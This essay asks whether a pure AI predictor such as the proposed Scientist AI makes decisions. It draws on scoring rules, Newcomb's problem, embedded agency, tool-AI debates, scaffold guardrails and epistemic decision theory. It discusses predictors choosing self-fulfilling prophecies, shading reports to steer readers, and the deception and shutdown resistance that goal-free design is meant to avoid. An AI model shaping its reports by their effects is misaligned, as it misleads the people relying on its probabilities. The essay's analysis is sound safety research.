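# Does a pure predictor face decision problems when it selects an answer?

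## Predictors, probabilities and the problems decision theory studies

A pure predictor is an AI system designed only to answer questions about the world. For example, someone asks how likely a drug is to pass its trial, and the system returns a probability. Its designers try to give it no preference about how things turn out. Some AI researchers favour such systems for safety reasons, since a machine without goals would have no reason to deceive people or resist shutdown.

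A pure predictor only states probabilities, but it gives one answer where it could have given others. People read the answer and act on it, and their actions may change what it describes. Decision theory studies how to choose among options whose results are uncertain. It is not obvious whether the theory applies to a pure predictor, and explaining why requires a few standard ideas about probability and choice.

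### Where the probability comes from

A prior is the probability a reasoner gives to a statement before considering some data, and a posterior is the probability the reasoner gives it afterwards. Suppose a new ferry company may or may not keep a spare boat. Its ferry sails on time on 80 percent of days if it does, and on 40 percent if it doesn't. A traveller who knows similar companies starts with a prior of 0.6 that there is a spare boat. On the first day the ferry leaves on time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, multiplies the prior of each theory by the probability of an on-time sailing if that theory is true. This gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for a spare boat and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for none. Dividing 0.48 by the total of 0.64 gives a posterior of 0.75 for a spare boat. The traveller can then average over both theories to forecast tomorrow's sailing, without deciding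 which is true. The probability that the ferry leaves on time is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Once the prior, the data and the question were fixed, she had no choices left to make in that calculation. A traveller with a more pessimistic prior would reach a different number, and both might be badly wrong about the ferry, but neither chooses a posterior the way one chooses a seat. This is the main reason to think that a predictor has nothing to decide.

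### Grading a forecast

Developers need to grade the probabilities a system produces, both to train it and to check it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, introduces the subject through his mathematics department's football tournaments, in which players submit probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and a formula scores each forecast against the result. For a yes-or-no event, the simplest formula is squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This score is a loss, so lower numbers are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the rule to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

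Suppose the true chance of an on-time sailing is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 loses 0.09 if the ferry is on time and 0.49 if it is late, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who reports 0.9 to look more decisive loses only 0.01 if the ferry is on time but 0.81 if it is late, and the expected loss rises to 0.25. In general, if the true chance is p and the report is r, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the second is zero only when r equals p.

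A scoring rule with this feature is called proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, then at a true chance of 0.7 the expected loss would be 0.42 for an honest report but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

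Developers also use the same rules as training objectives, adjusting a model to minimize its average loss over many examples. This is sensible because, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, the forecasts with the lowest expected loss under a strictly proper rule are the true probabilities of the outcomes given the inputs. With finite data and a finite model, training yields an approximation of those probabilities.

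However, properness guarantees only that honest reports maximise the expected score, and a forecaster may care about something else that depends on the score. MacKay was leading his department's first tournament with a few games to go, and to protect his lead he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. The scoring rule was proper, but a prize for finishing first is not proportional to the score, so it did not reward his best estimates. The definition also relies on the report not changing the event's probability, which is a safe assumption for a football forecast in a sealed envelope but much less safe for a published probability that a bank will fail.

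### A proposal to build such a system

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) bring these ideas together in Scientist AI, their proposed alternative to AI agents that plan and act for themselves. Its world model generates theories to explain the observed data and weights them by their posterior probability, with a prior that favours theories that can be stated briefly. Its inference machine, in practice a neural network, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaging over the theories much as the traveller averaged over hers. The researchers argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the means to giving probabilities, and aims to leave out the goals. Their most important claim for this question is that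 every properly posed query has one correct probability according to the world model, and that the training objective has its optimum at exactly that probability, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom in what it outputs. They accept that a real network will only come near this optimum. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), formally defines the predictor as an approximation to the posterior on a fixed dataset.

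### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities have to depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he may as well not study. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. But a probability can depend on an act in more than one way. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in which these kinds of dependence differ.

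A person faces two boxes. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and the opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A forecaster who is right 99 percent of the time has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was that she would take that box alone.

| | Forecaster predicted one box | Forecaster predicted both boxes |
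|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, she should treat her own choice as evidence of what the forecaster predicted. If she takes one box, the forecaster very probably foresaw it, and the option is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. If she takes both, the million is very probably missing, and the option is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. So she should take one box. Under causal decision theory, she should count only what her choice would bring about. The forecaster has finished, and nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes. Whatever the probability that the million is there, taking both boxes leaves her exactly 1,000 dollars better off, so she should take both.

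Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Critics of causal theory stress that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be wise to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand, even though the act remains irrational. Evidential theory also faces an awkward case. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A simple evidential reasoner gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though quitting doesn't prevent cancer. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, cite the philosopher David Lewis's description of such behaviour as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

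Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a third view in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere that procedure, or an accurate model of it, is used. Their agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the forecaster uses such a model, and smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not.

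Each of these theories relies on a different kind of supposition. Evidential theory uses conditioning, which means treating a fact as learned. If we learn that a neighbour has left home with an umbrella, for example, rain becomes more likely. Causal theory uses intervention, which means treating a fact as set from outside. Handing the neighbour an umbrella does not change the chance of rain. Functional theory needs a logical counterfactual, which means supposing that a fixed computation gives a result it does not in fact give. If 7 × 8 were 54, every calculator that works correctly would show 54.

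Logical counterfactuals have the weakest formal basis. Soares and Fallenstein, who favour them, acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to formalise them. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a mathematical falsehood entails everything, so without some further account, there is no sensible answer to what would follow if one were true. The difficulty persisted in 2025, when *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which presents a framework for agents that learn alongside other agents, set functional theory aside as hard to formalise in its setting. The paper builds instead on a form of evidential theory, partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions.

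### A reasoner inside the world

Newcomb's problem is strange because the chooser's reasoning also takes place in the forecaster's head. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as one consequence of the agent being part of the world it reasons about. Much of the theory of rational action instead places the agent outside the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same sort of parts. There may be no clear boundary around its inputs and outputs, and a full account of its world would have to include the agent itself.

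"Embedded Agency" lists four areas of difficulty for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The first is decision theory, and the others are modelling a world too large to fit in the model, handing work to a more capable successor, and keeping the agent's own parts from working against it. Choice is difficult because the agent will take only one action, and which action it takes is a fact about the world that it might be able to work out in advance. It then becomes unclear what it means to ask what would happen if the agent did something else.

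In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, which involves no choice between boxes or bills, someone wants an accurate map of the final route of a road that is still under construction. The construction crew will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map the person draws can be accurate, because the route depends on the map. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under modelling the world, not decision theory. The placement is suggestive, because the mapmaker faces this problem while aiming only for accuracy.

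A predictor whose reports people read is in the mapmaker's position, though the people around it are seldom so contrary. Suppose the ferry company prints the probability of an on-time sailing on its timetable, a high figure draws a crowd, and the crowd slows the boarding. The traveller's 0.7 did not account for this effect. To find a figure that will still be right once passengers have read it, someone or something has to work out what would happen under different printed figures. This looks very like the comparison of options that decision theory tries to make precise. In other cases, several figures might each come true if printed. Bengio and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 and granted that even a purely predictive AI might then be free, in effect, to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide.

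On a simple picture, however, the prior and the data determine the posterior, and no one chooses it. A system that faithfully reports that probability may never have to compare one possible report with another. But it may have to compare them whenever the probability depends partly on the report itself. Must a pure predictor work out what would happen if it answered differently, and which answer it should give, or does faithfully reporting a posterior avoid both questions?

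## Is giving one answer among many a choice?

A predictor that reports 0.7 could, in some sense, have reported 0.6 or 0.9. According to the following argument, this is enough to mean that the predictor faces a decision.

1. The predictor can give any of several outputs.
2. Which output it gives makes a difference to what happens next.
3. Something settles which output it gives.
4. To settle among options with different consequences is to decide.
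5. Deciding requires a view of what each option would bring about.

If all five premises are true, the predictor needs a view of what each possible answer would bring about. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory differ on how to form that view, so the predictor would have to side with one of them before it could answer anything. Comparing the predictor with a thermometer, a pocket calculator, a chess engine and a human weather forecaster helps to show where the argument is weak.

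### Testing the premises

The claim that several outputs are possible can mean that the output format has room for several values, or that the device could give different outputs for the same input. A thermometer with a scale from −20 to 50 degrees has several possible outputs only in the first sense, because in a room at 19 degrees a working one always reads 19. But the fact that the input fixes the output doesn't show that a device has no options. A chess engine without any randomness also returns the same move every time from the same position, and we still describe it as picking among the twenty legal opening moves. Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent, too, takes only one action, and which one it takes is a fact about the world. So it seems better to grant the premise in the first, weaker sense and look for the problem with the argument elsewhere.

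All four outputs have consequences. A parent who reads 39 on a thermometer calls a doctor, a pharmacist measures a dose by the number on a calculator, and a farmer who hears that rain is likely leaves the hay uncut. But causing things is not enough to make a system an agent, according to Bengio's (2025) conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The system must also achieve its goals robustly, despite randomness and even adversaries.

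A process also determines the output in every case, but the kind of process differs. Heat expands the liquid in the thermometer, and circuits carry out the multiplication. The chess engine lists the legal moves, searches through the replies to each and plays the move with the best evaluation. The forecaster reads her instruments and arrives at a number.

The argument fails at the step from settling to deciding. Thermal expansion settles which reading a thermometer gives, and different readings have different consequences, but nobody thinks that the thermometer decides. If a defender insists that it does, in a thin sense that covers any process with an outcome, then deciding no longer requires a view of what each option would lead to, since thermometers have no views. The argument depends on the thin sense of "decide" in its fourth premise and a richer sense in its fifth.

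This defeats the argument as it stands, but it does not show that predictors have nothing to decide. Some processes, such as the chess engine's search, do select an output by considering its results. The forecaster could use either kind of process. If she works out a 30 percent chance of rain and announces it, her method is close to the calculator's. If she instead announces 60 percent because she would like people to carry umbrellas, she has compared announcements by their effects. Her listeners hear only a number in both cases. To know whether a predictor faces a decision problem, we have to know how it gets from the query to the answer.

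### Three ways to select an output

The word "select" can refer to at least three procedures. One is plain computation, in which a rule turns the input into an output and no alternative appears at any step. The traveller in the ferry example did this when she applied Bayes' rule to the company's sailings.

Matching means comparing several candidates and keeping the one closest to a fixed target. Someone who looks for the square root of 2 by trial is matching. They might square 1.4 to get 1.96 and 1.5 to get 2.25, then keep 1.4 because 1.96 is closer to 2. A developer who adjusts a forecasting model to reduce its squared error on past data is also matching.

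Choosing by results means working out what would follow from outputting each candidate, then picking the one with the best results. The chess engine chooses its moves this way, and the forecaster who cares whether people carry umbrellas chooses her announcements this way.

Suppose the ferry's chance of sailing on time is 0.7, whatever the timetable lists, and the company considers printing 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Matching by squared distance selects 0.7, because the squared distances from 0.7 are 0.04, 0 and 0.04. This requires only the number 0.7, which was available before anyone had thought of a candidate. A manager who wants to sell tickets expects 100 passengers if the timetable lists 0.5, 140 if it lists 0.7 and 200 if it lists 0.9, so she prints 0.9. She needs an estimate of demand for each figure, and she can check only the estimate for the figure she prints.

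The same difference shows up when we write the procedures as formulas, with x for the input and r for the output:

- Plain computation: r = g(x).
- Matching: choose the r that minimises the distance between r and T(x), where T(x) is the target.
- Choosing by results: choose the r that maximises the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o if the output is r) × U(o), where U(o) is the value of outcome o.

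In matching, r appears in the distance but not in the target. Only the last formula has a term for how the world would be under each output the system could give. This counterfactual is the term that rival decision theories interpret differently.

A forecaster can calculate the expected loss from a report under a scoring rule without predicting how anyone will react to it. If the chance of an event is 0.7 and she reports 0.9, her expected loss is 0.25. That loss is a result of her report, but she uses the same 0.7 to calculate the loss for every report she considers. She could not do this if the chance depended on her report.

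Raymond D raised a better objection in the forum discussion of the Scientist AI proposal, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2025. Raymond D complained that the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents, and pointed out that one could easily train a system that only classifies chess moves by quality. Such a system would differ from a chess-playing agent, on this argument, only in that people label its outputs "classifications" and not "moves".

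The classifier does have to work out what would follow from each move. To grade a knight move, it supposes that White moves the knight, not that its own display shows a particular grade. If the knight move wins 54 percent of the time, then 0.54 is the right grade whatever the display shows. So the classifier computes or matches, even though the fact it matches is about the results of somebody's act. If the display is connected to a robot arm that plays the top-graded move, then giving a move the top grade means playing it, and the combined system chooses by results, although the classifier itself is unchanged. Raymond D is right that nothing inside the classifier marks the difference. The difference depends on what the classifier is connected to, so we have to say whether we are asking about the classifier alone or the combined system.

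### The tool AI exchange

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research organisation focused on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. He said tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and that it was a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something.

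In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, had already considered an AI that only answers questions. He argued that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found the passage vague and noted that it did not address the analogy to ordinary software.

Yudkowsky's 2012 answer focused on what the short description of a tool leaves out. A route planner cannot check every route, so it searches with heuristics, which partly determine the route it returns. The description leaves out even more about how the tool reports to the user. If the reasons for a plan involve billions of positions in a search tree, the program has to condense them, and it can do so in many ways. A program that picks the explanation most likely to leave the user with accurate beliefs has to model the user and compare explanations by their effect on him,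 so it is choosing by results even in a step that sounded like mere display.

I think this is the strongest part of his reply, but it applies less to a pure predictor than to Karnofsky's planner, because a single probability needs no condensing.

A commenter on the post raised a problem that bears more directly on predictors. Moving from agents to tools does not remove the puzzles in the prediction step, because a tool still has to evaluate something like "if people carry out this action" or "if this computation outputs this action". For one driver on a quiet road, both conditions give the same travel time. But a route that would take one driver 20 minutes may take 50 if the program recommends it to ten thousand drivers, and a program that supposes only that one user takes the route will get the time wrong.

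### One correct answer per query

Bengio and colleagues gave their fullest reply to worries of this kind in July 2026. The predictor has no need to settle its answer by consequences, they argue, because each query has one correct probability, as the 2025 proposal already held. The later paper defines that probability exactly. Let y be the statement in question, x the context supplied with it, P₀ the prior, and Dₙ a fixed dataset of n records. The target is the posterior

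Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

By definition, the conditional probability P₀(y | x, Dₙ) equals P₀(y and x and Dₙ) divided by P₀(x and Dₙ). If the prior gives the context x and the data Dₙ together a probability above zero, this ratio is a single number that doesn't depend on the preferences of whoever computes it.

They also require a training objective whose loss is zero at this posterior and above zero for every other predictor. If another predictor tied with the posterior, something other than the loss would determine which one training reaches. They use the posterior as their standard of honesty because it has no separate reporting policy, so once someone has worked out the probability, there is no further question about what to report. In the terms used above, the target is a plain computation and training is a form of matching.

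The answer is unique only given the prior and the data. Picking those is a real choice, but designers make it before any query arrives.

A harder problem is that no trained network reaches the optimum exactly. Consider a case with two queries, whose posteriors are 0.3 and 0.6, where the loss is the average squared gap between answer and posterior. Predictors that answer (0.4, 0.6), (0.2, 0.6) or (0.3, 0.7) all have a loss of 0.005. Infinitely many other predictors share that loss, although only one reaches the minimum of zero.

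Raymond D had a related worry about the 2025 version, that a very capable system might pick among several world models that all fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers. The exact posterior averages over such models instead of picking one. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system would average across both, with no drive to run an experiment that would separate them. The worry remains open for a real network, and Bengio and colleagues accept that training draws from a very large space of possible predictors. But the fact that training could produce different predictors does not by itself make the result a choice. Thermometers from the same factory differ by a tenth of a degree because of variations in the glass. Similarly, the random starting values and the order of the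 training data determine which predictor a network becomes, provided that training never favours a predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence-invariance.

### The predictor and the deployed answer

The other half of their reply separates what the predictor computes from what people see. The trained predictor, Q, returns a number strictly between 0 and 1 for every query. It cannot abstain, and it keeps no record of earlier queries. The deployed answer is whatever the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, releases to users. This may be Q's number, a different number or a notice that there is no prediction. Within the model, the deployed answer is a future event, and Q can assign probabilities to it as it can to tomorrow's rainfall.

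The two can differ because of a check the designers call a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries Q for the probability of some specified harm if the answer is released and if no answer is released. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the probability of harm is 1 percent when the scaffold withholds the answer and 2 percent when it releases it, the log-odds rise by about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

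The guardrail chooses between releasing an answer and abstaining based on the consequences. Bengio and colleagues call it intentionally sensitive to consequences, but they argue that this sensitivity sits in code with explicit criteria that people can audit, rather than in Q's learned weights. When several answers would each come true if released, the scaffold also has to select one, again using criteria its designers set in advance.

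Much of the five-premise argument's plausibility comes from treating Q's number and the deployed answer as the same output. The claim that outputs have consequences is about deployed answers, since a number that nobody releases affects nobody outside the system. But the claim that the predictor settles which output occurs is about Q's number. The two coincide in everyday use, so the shift between them is easy to miss.

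Even with this separation, Q must still reason about counterfactuals. The guardrail works only if Q can estimate the chance of harm supposing that a given answer goes out, and Bengio and colleagues require training to cover such questions. Q is like an adviser who tells a minister what each of three announcements would lead to but has no vote on which one to make. Q therefore handles one of the two questions a decision-maker faces, what would happen under each answer, while the scaffold handles the other, which answer to give.

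### Agency as a matter of degree

Fornasiere and colleagues work at LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the Scientist AI. They define agency in general using the three ingredients of dangerous agency from the 2025 proposal, and treat each as a matter of degree. They call the means to affect the world affordances, which are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. They describe goals in terms of goal-directedness, the capacity to prefer some outcomes and favour behaviour that leads to them. They define intelligence as the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has a high degree of all three.

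Their argument depends mostly on goal-directedness, which they define as breaking a prior symmetry between outcomes by preferring one to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic score is not goal-directed, but it would be if its designers gave one class double weight.

The weighted classifier shows that this definition covers more than choosing by results. Under the logarithmic score, doubling the weight on "yes" moves the best report from p to 2p/(1 + p), so a true chance of 0.3 produces a report of about 0.46. The classifier is biased, and it is fair to say that its training objective contains a preference. But it still only matches a fixed target, which does not require estimating what a report of 0.46 would lead to. Finding this sort of goal-directedness in a predictor would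 be a reason to distrust its numbers, but it would not show that the predictor faces the questions decision theory studies.

A choice can also involve hardly any agency by Bengio's proposed measure, which is how unlikely random behaviour would be to achieve the same goal. He estimates that in the board game Go, about one move in a hundred is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player needs about a hundred such moves. Random play would therefore succeed with a probability of 0.01 to the power of 100, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is about 664 bits. By contrast, if a forecaster picks one whole percentage out of 101 to get people to carry umbrellas, a random pick would achieve the same goal with a probability of at least 1 in 101, which is less than 7 bits. She has certainly made a choice, so whether a system chooses is a different question from whether it is a dangerous agent.

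### A test from the forum debate

One participant in the discussion of the 2025 proposal claimed that an AI is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another replied that the test is whether its outputs have to change when people plan to respond differently. Powerful agents are worrying because they select outputs to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them, so their outputs have to change. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, selects its outputs by a criterion such as truth, which does not depend on how people respond.

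We can test this by imagining that the question and the evidence stay fixed while what people will do with the answer varies, and seeing whether the answer changes. The calculator's answer doesn't change, since it displays 56 whatever the pharmacist does next. The forecaster who just reads her instruments also gives the same answer, because umbrellas don't affect the rain. The forecaster who exaggerates would change her answer, because she would have no reason to announce 60 percent if her listeners began to carry umbrellas at 30.

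The hard case is the ferry whose timetable draws a crowd. Suppose its chance of sailing on time is 0.7 if passengers ignore the timetable, and 0.6 if the company prints 0.7 and they react. If the passengers' reaction changes, the ferry's chance of sailing on time changes too, so a predictor designed only for accuracy would change its answer, just as an agent would. The participant who proposed the test knew of this gap in it, and set self-fulfilling prophecies aside in a footnote.

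Part of the test survives if we distinguish the criterion from the answer. The criterion is still truth, however the passengers behave, and only the number that meets it varies. But matching required a target that we could fix before looking at any candidate. Here the chance of an on-time sailing depends on the figure the company prints, so T(x) depends on r. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator that ignores its own influence risks systematic error, and that one that takes it into account could select self-fulfilling outputs.

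A feedback loop alone is not enough to cause this. If someone turns up the heating whenever a thermometer reads below 18 degrees, its readings influence the temperature. But the thermometer never has to anticipate anything, because each reading concerns the present and the response only affects later readings. The ferry company, by contrast, has to print its figure before the passengers react, so it has to anticipate their reaction.

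The uniqueness claim still holds in the ferry case. The posterior gives one probability of an on-time sailing if the company prints nothing and another if it prints 0.7, and each question has one correct answer. But the posterior doesn't determine which of these probabilities belongs on the timetable, so Bengio and colleagues leave that to the scaffold.

### Choosing what to compute

Yudkowsky's remark from 2008 suggests another objection, which applies even when nobody reads the answer. No computer can calculate an exact posterior, because that requires averaging over every theory that might bear on the question. A real predictor has limited time, so it has to examine some considerations and skip others. Something must determine which ones it examines, and that selection can affect the result.

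The Scientist AI has a component for this purpose, the Explainer, which is a trained model that proposes a small set of unobserved statements relevant to a query. Q then assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over them to get its answer. If the query is whether a drug will pass its trial, the Explainer might propose that the drug binds to its intended target. If Q gives this a probability of 0.5, and gives the drug a 0.6 chance of passing if it binds and 0.1 if it does not, the average is 0.35. The Explainer might instead propose that the trial has enough patients. If Q gives this a probability of 0.8, and gives the drug a 0.5 chance of passing with enough patients and 0.2 without, the average is 0.44.

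The laws of probability require the two routes to agree for an exact posterior. An approximate predictor can give 0.35 by one route and 0.44 by the other, so whatever picks the route influences the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues call this component the generator, and argue that it need not be as neutral as the part that estimates probabilities, because a neutral estimator will evaluate whatever the generator produces. The drug example suggests that a neutral estimator is not enough, since every probability in it could be an honest estimate and the result would still depend on what the Explainer had produced.

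Bengio and colleagues offer two remedies that would reduce the gap but not close it. The system can sample several sets of statements and average the results, which here would give about 0.40. Training should also reduce the disagreement, since the objective penalises sets of probabilities that are inconsistent with one another.

I think a bounded predictor does make choices, in a limited way. To use computing time well, something has to estimate which line of thought would improve the answer most, and that means predicting what each option would bring about. But the options are steps of reasoning, and what matters is how close they bring the answer to a posterior that the prior and the data have already fixed. Comparing them doesn't require estimating how readers will react to 0.35 or to 0.44. The Explainer may not even compare options at run time, if it simply produces the kind of proposal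 that reduced error during training.

The question is harder when thinking involves looking things up. Karnofsky wrote that a tool takes its data as fixed and, if more data would help, reports what it would collect and why. Bengio and colleagues allow lookups under three conditions. A lookup has to reduce the error on the current query, its result may be used only as information to condition on, and success for any learned component that selects lookups should mean better prediction, not effects in the world. These conditions suit a search through stored documents, since reading the ferry's maintenance log doesn't affect the ferry. But telephoning the captain to ask whether he expects to leave on time might well get him to hurry, so a scaffold that allowed such a call would have to treat it as an action and weigh its effects.

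## Can holding a probability be judged as an act?

A forecaster clearly acts when she announces a 60 percent chance of rain to make people carry umbrellas. It is less clear that she acts when she privately thinks the chance is 30 percent. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence, which ranges from 0 (certain disbelief) to 1 (certain belief). Some use decision theory to assess credences, even those that nobody announces.

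In epistemic decision theory, the options are credences, and their value is their accuracy, usually measured by squared error. This is part of a wider programme called accuracy-first epistemology, which Konek and Levinstein describe in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* as the view that accuracy is the fundamental good of belief. On this view, we should follow the familiar rules for credences because doing so is a good way to be accurate. These rules include probabilism, which requires credences to obey the laws of probability, and conditionalization, which requires people to update on what they learn using Bayes' rule, as the traveller did in the ferry example.

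In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce gave a well-known argument for probabilism, the view that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, which don't add up to 1. Her total squared error is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With 0.5 in each, it would be 0.50 either way. As Carr explains in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Joyce proved that for a range of accuracy measures, whenever credences break the laws of probability, some other credences are more accurate in every possible world. But the comparison assumes that whether it rains does not depend on what she believes.

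### The Garden of Epistemic Imps

In 2013 Hilary Greaves published several cases without this independence. In the most troublesome one, Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2. So each has a one-half chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

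Whatever x is, Emily's best credence in each hidden child's appearance is the chance itself, 1 − x/2. The expected squared error for an event with chance p is then p(1 − p), so her total expected error is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

Konek and Levinstein derive the same expression. Honesty (x = 1) gives an error of 2.5, all of it from uncertainty about the ten children. The error is only 1 if Emily denies the evident (x = 0), and all of that comes from the child on the lawn. Because the error keeps rising from x = 0 to x = 1, honesty is the worst credence Emily could have.

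The best credence depends on the number of hidden children. With exactly four, the terms in x cancel and the total expected inaccuracy is 1 for every credence. With fewer than four, honesty is best, and with more than four, denial is best. In denial, Emily trades an error about one statement for accuracy about others, and scoring by total inaccuracy allows this. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to this general pattern. He compares it to ethical theories that start from what is good and end up approving implausible trade-offs in what people should do.

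Switching to another measure of accuracy does not help much. *Accuracy and the Imps* sets out the logarithmic rule alongside squared error. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to what actually happened, so Emily's penalty would be infinite if she were certain that the lawn is empty. But with a credence of 0.06, her total penalty would be about 4.2, compared with 6.9 for honesty, so she would still do better by almost denying what she sees. Konek and Levinstein grant that for any measure of accuracy, someone can construct a case in which accepting the bribe gives the best score.

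Greaves argued that any plausible accuracy-first theory would approve of the bribe, although our ordinary idea of rational belief does not.

### Fit and influence

Konek and Levinstein think that Emily's case conflates assessing a belief with assessing the act of adopting it. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Philosophers say that desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit and beliefs have a mind-to-world one. An act is good if it makes the world match what the person wants, while a belief is good if it matches the world. A belief may also change the world, but that is not what makes it a good belief.

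The two assessments use different formulas. Let c be a person's present credences, q the credences she is considering, and I(q, w) the error of q if the world is w.

- Judged as a state, q has an expected error of Σ c(w) × I(q, w).
- Judged as an act, q has an expected error of Σ c(w if she adopts q) × I(q, w).

Both formulas have the same error term. But in the second, the probability of each world depends on the option, as in causal decision theory, so applying it requires a view of what would happen if she believed something else.

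Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. The visible child is there and the other ten are coming out, so credences of 1 for all eleven children would have an error of 0, while hers have an error of 1. But if she adopted those credences, each hidden child would have only a one-half chance of appearing, and her expected error would be 5. She should regard those credences as a better picture of the world than her own, even though adopting them would make her less accurate. Konek and Levinstein conclude that taking the bribe may be a sensible act for someone who wants only accuracy, but that it leaves her in an irrational state of belief.

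However, once Emily is certain that the lawn is empty, her expected error is 0 according to her own credences, so she would judge that nothing is wrong. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle that requires her to estimate errors using the chances her evidence establishes, even if her credences disagree with them. They concede that the principle is not fully general, because it would fail if someone gained accuracy by having false beliefs about the chances themselves. Their verdict on Emily therefore depends on what her evidence supports as well as on direction of fit.

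Their test for a rational state is whether the person should, given her evidence, prefer some other state to her own. They apply it to two more of Greaves's cases and a variant. In Leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her the less she expects it. In the variant, the boss will certainly promote Alice if her credence that she'll be promoted is below one half, and certainly won't otherwise.

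| Case | Chance of the event at credence x | Credence with the lowest expected error if adopted | Credence that passes the test for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imps | 1 − x/2 for each hidden child | 0 in the visible child | 1 in the visible child |
| Leap | x | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Promotion variant | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | None |

The test gives a satisfying answer in Emily's case but no guidance in Bob's. His credence matches the chance whether he is certain he'll clear the chasm or certain he'll fall. Konek and Levinstein accept this. In their view, epistemic rationality identifies bad epistemic states but does not prescribe what to do.

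They also have a reason for treating the assessment of acts as practical. Building a particle collider or reading a sister's diary can make someone's beliefs more accurate, and the second formula applies equally to these acts. Yet a person who leaves the diary alone is not being epistemically irrational. If rational belief doesn't require reading the diary just because doing so would improve accuracy, it is hard to see why it should require adopting a credence for that reason.

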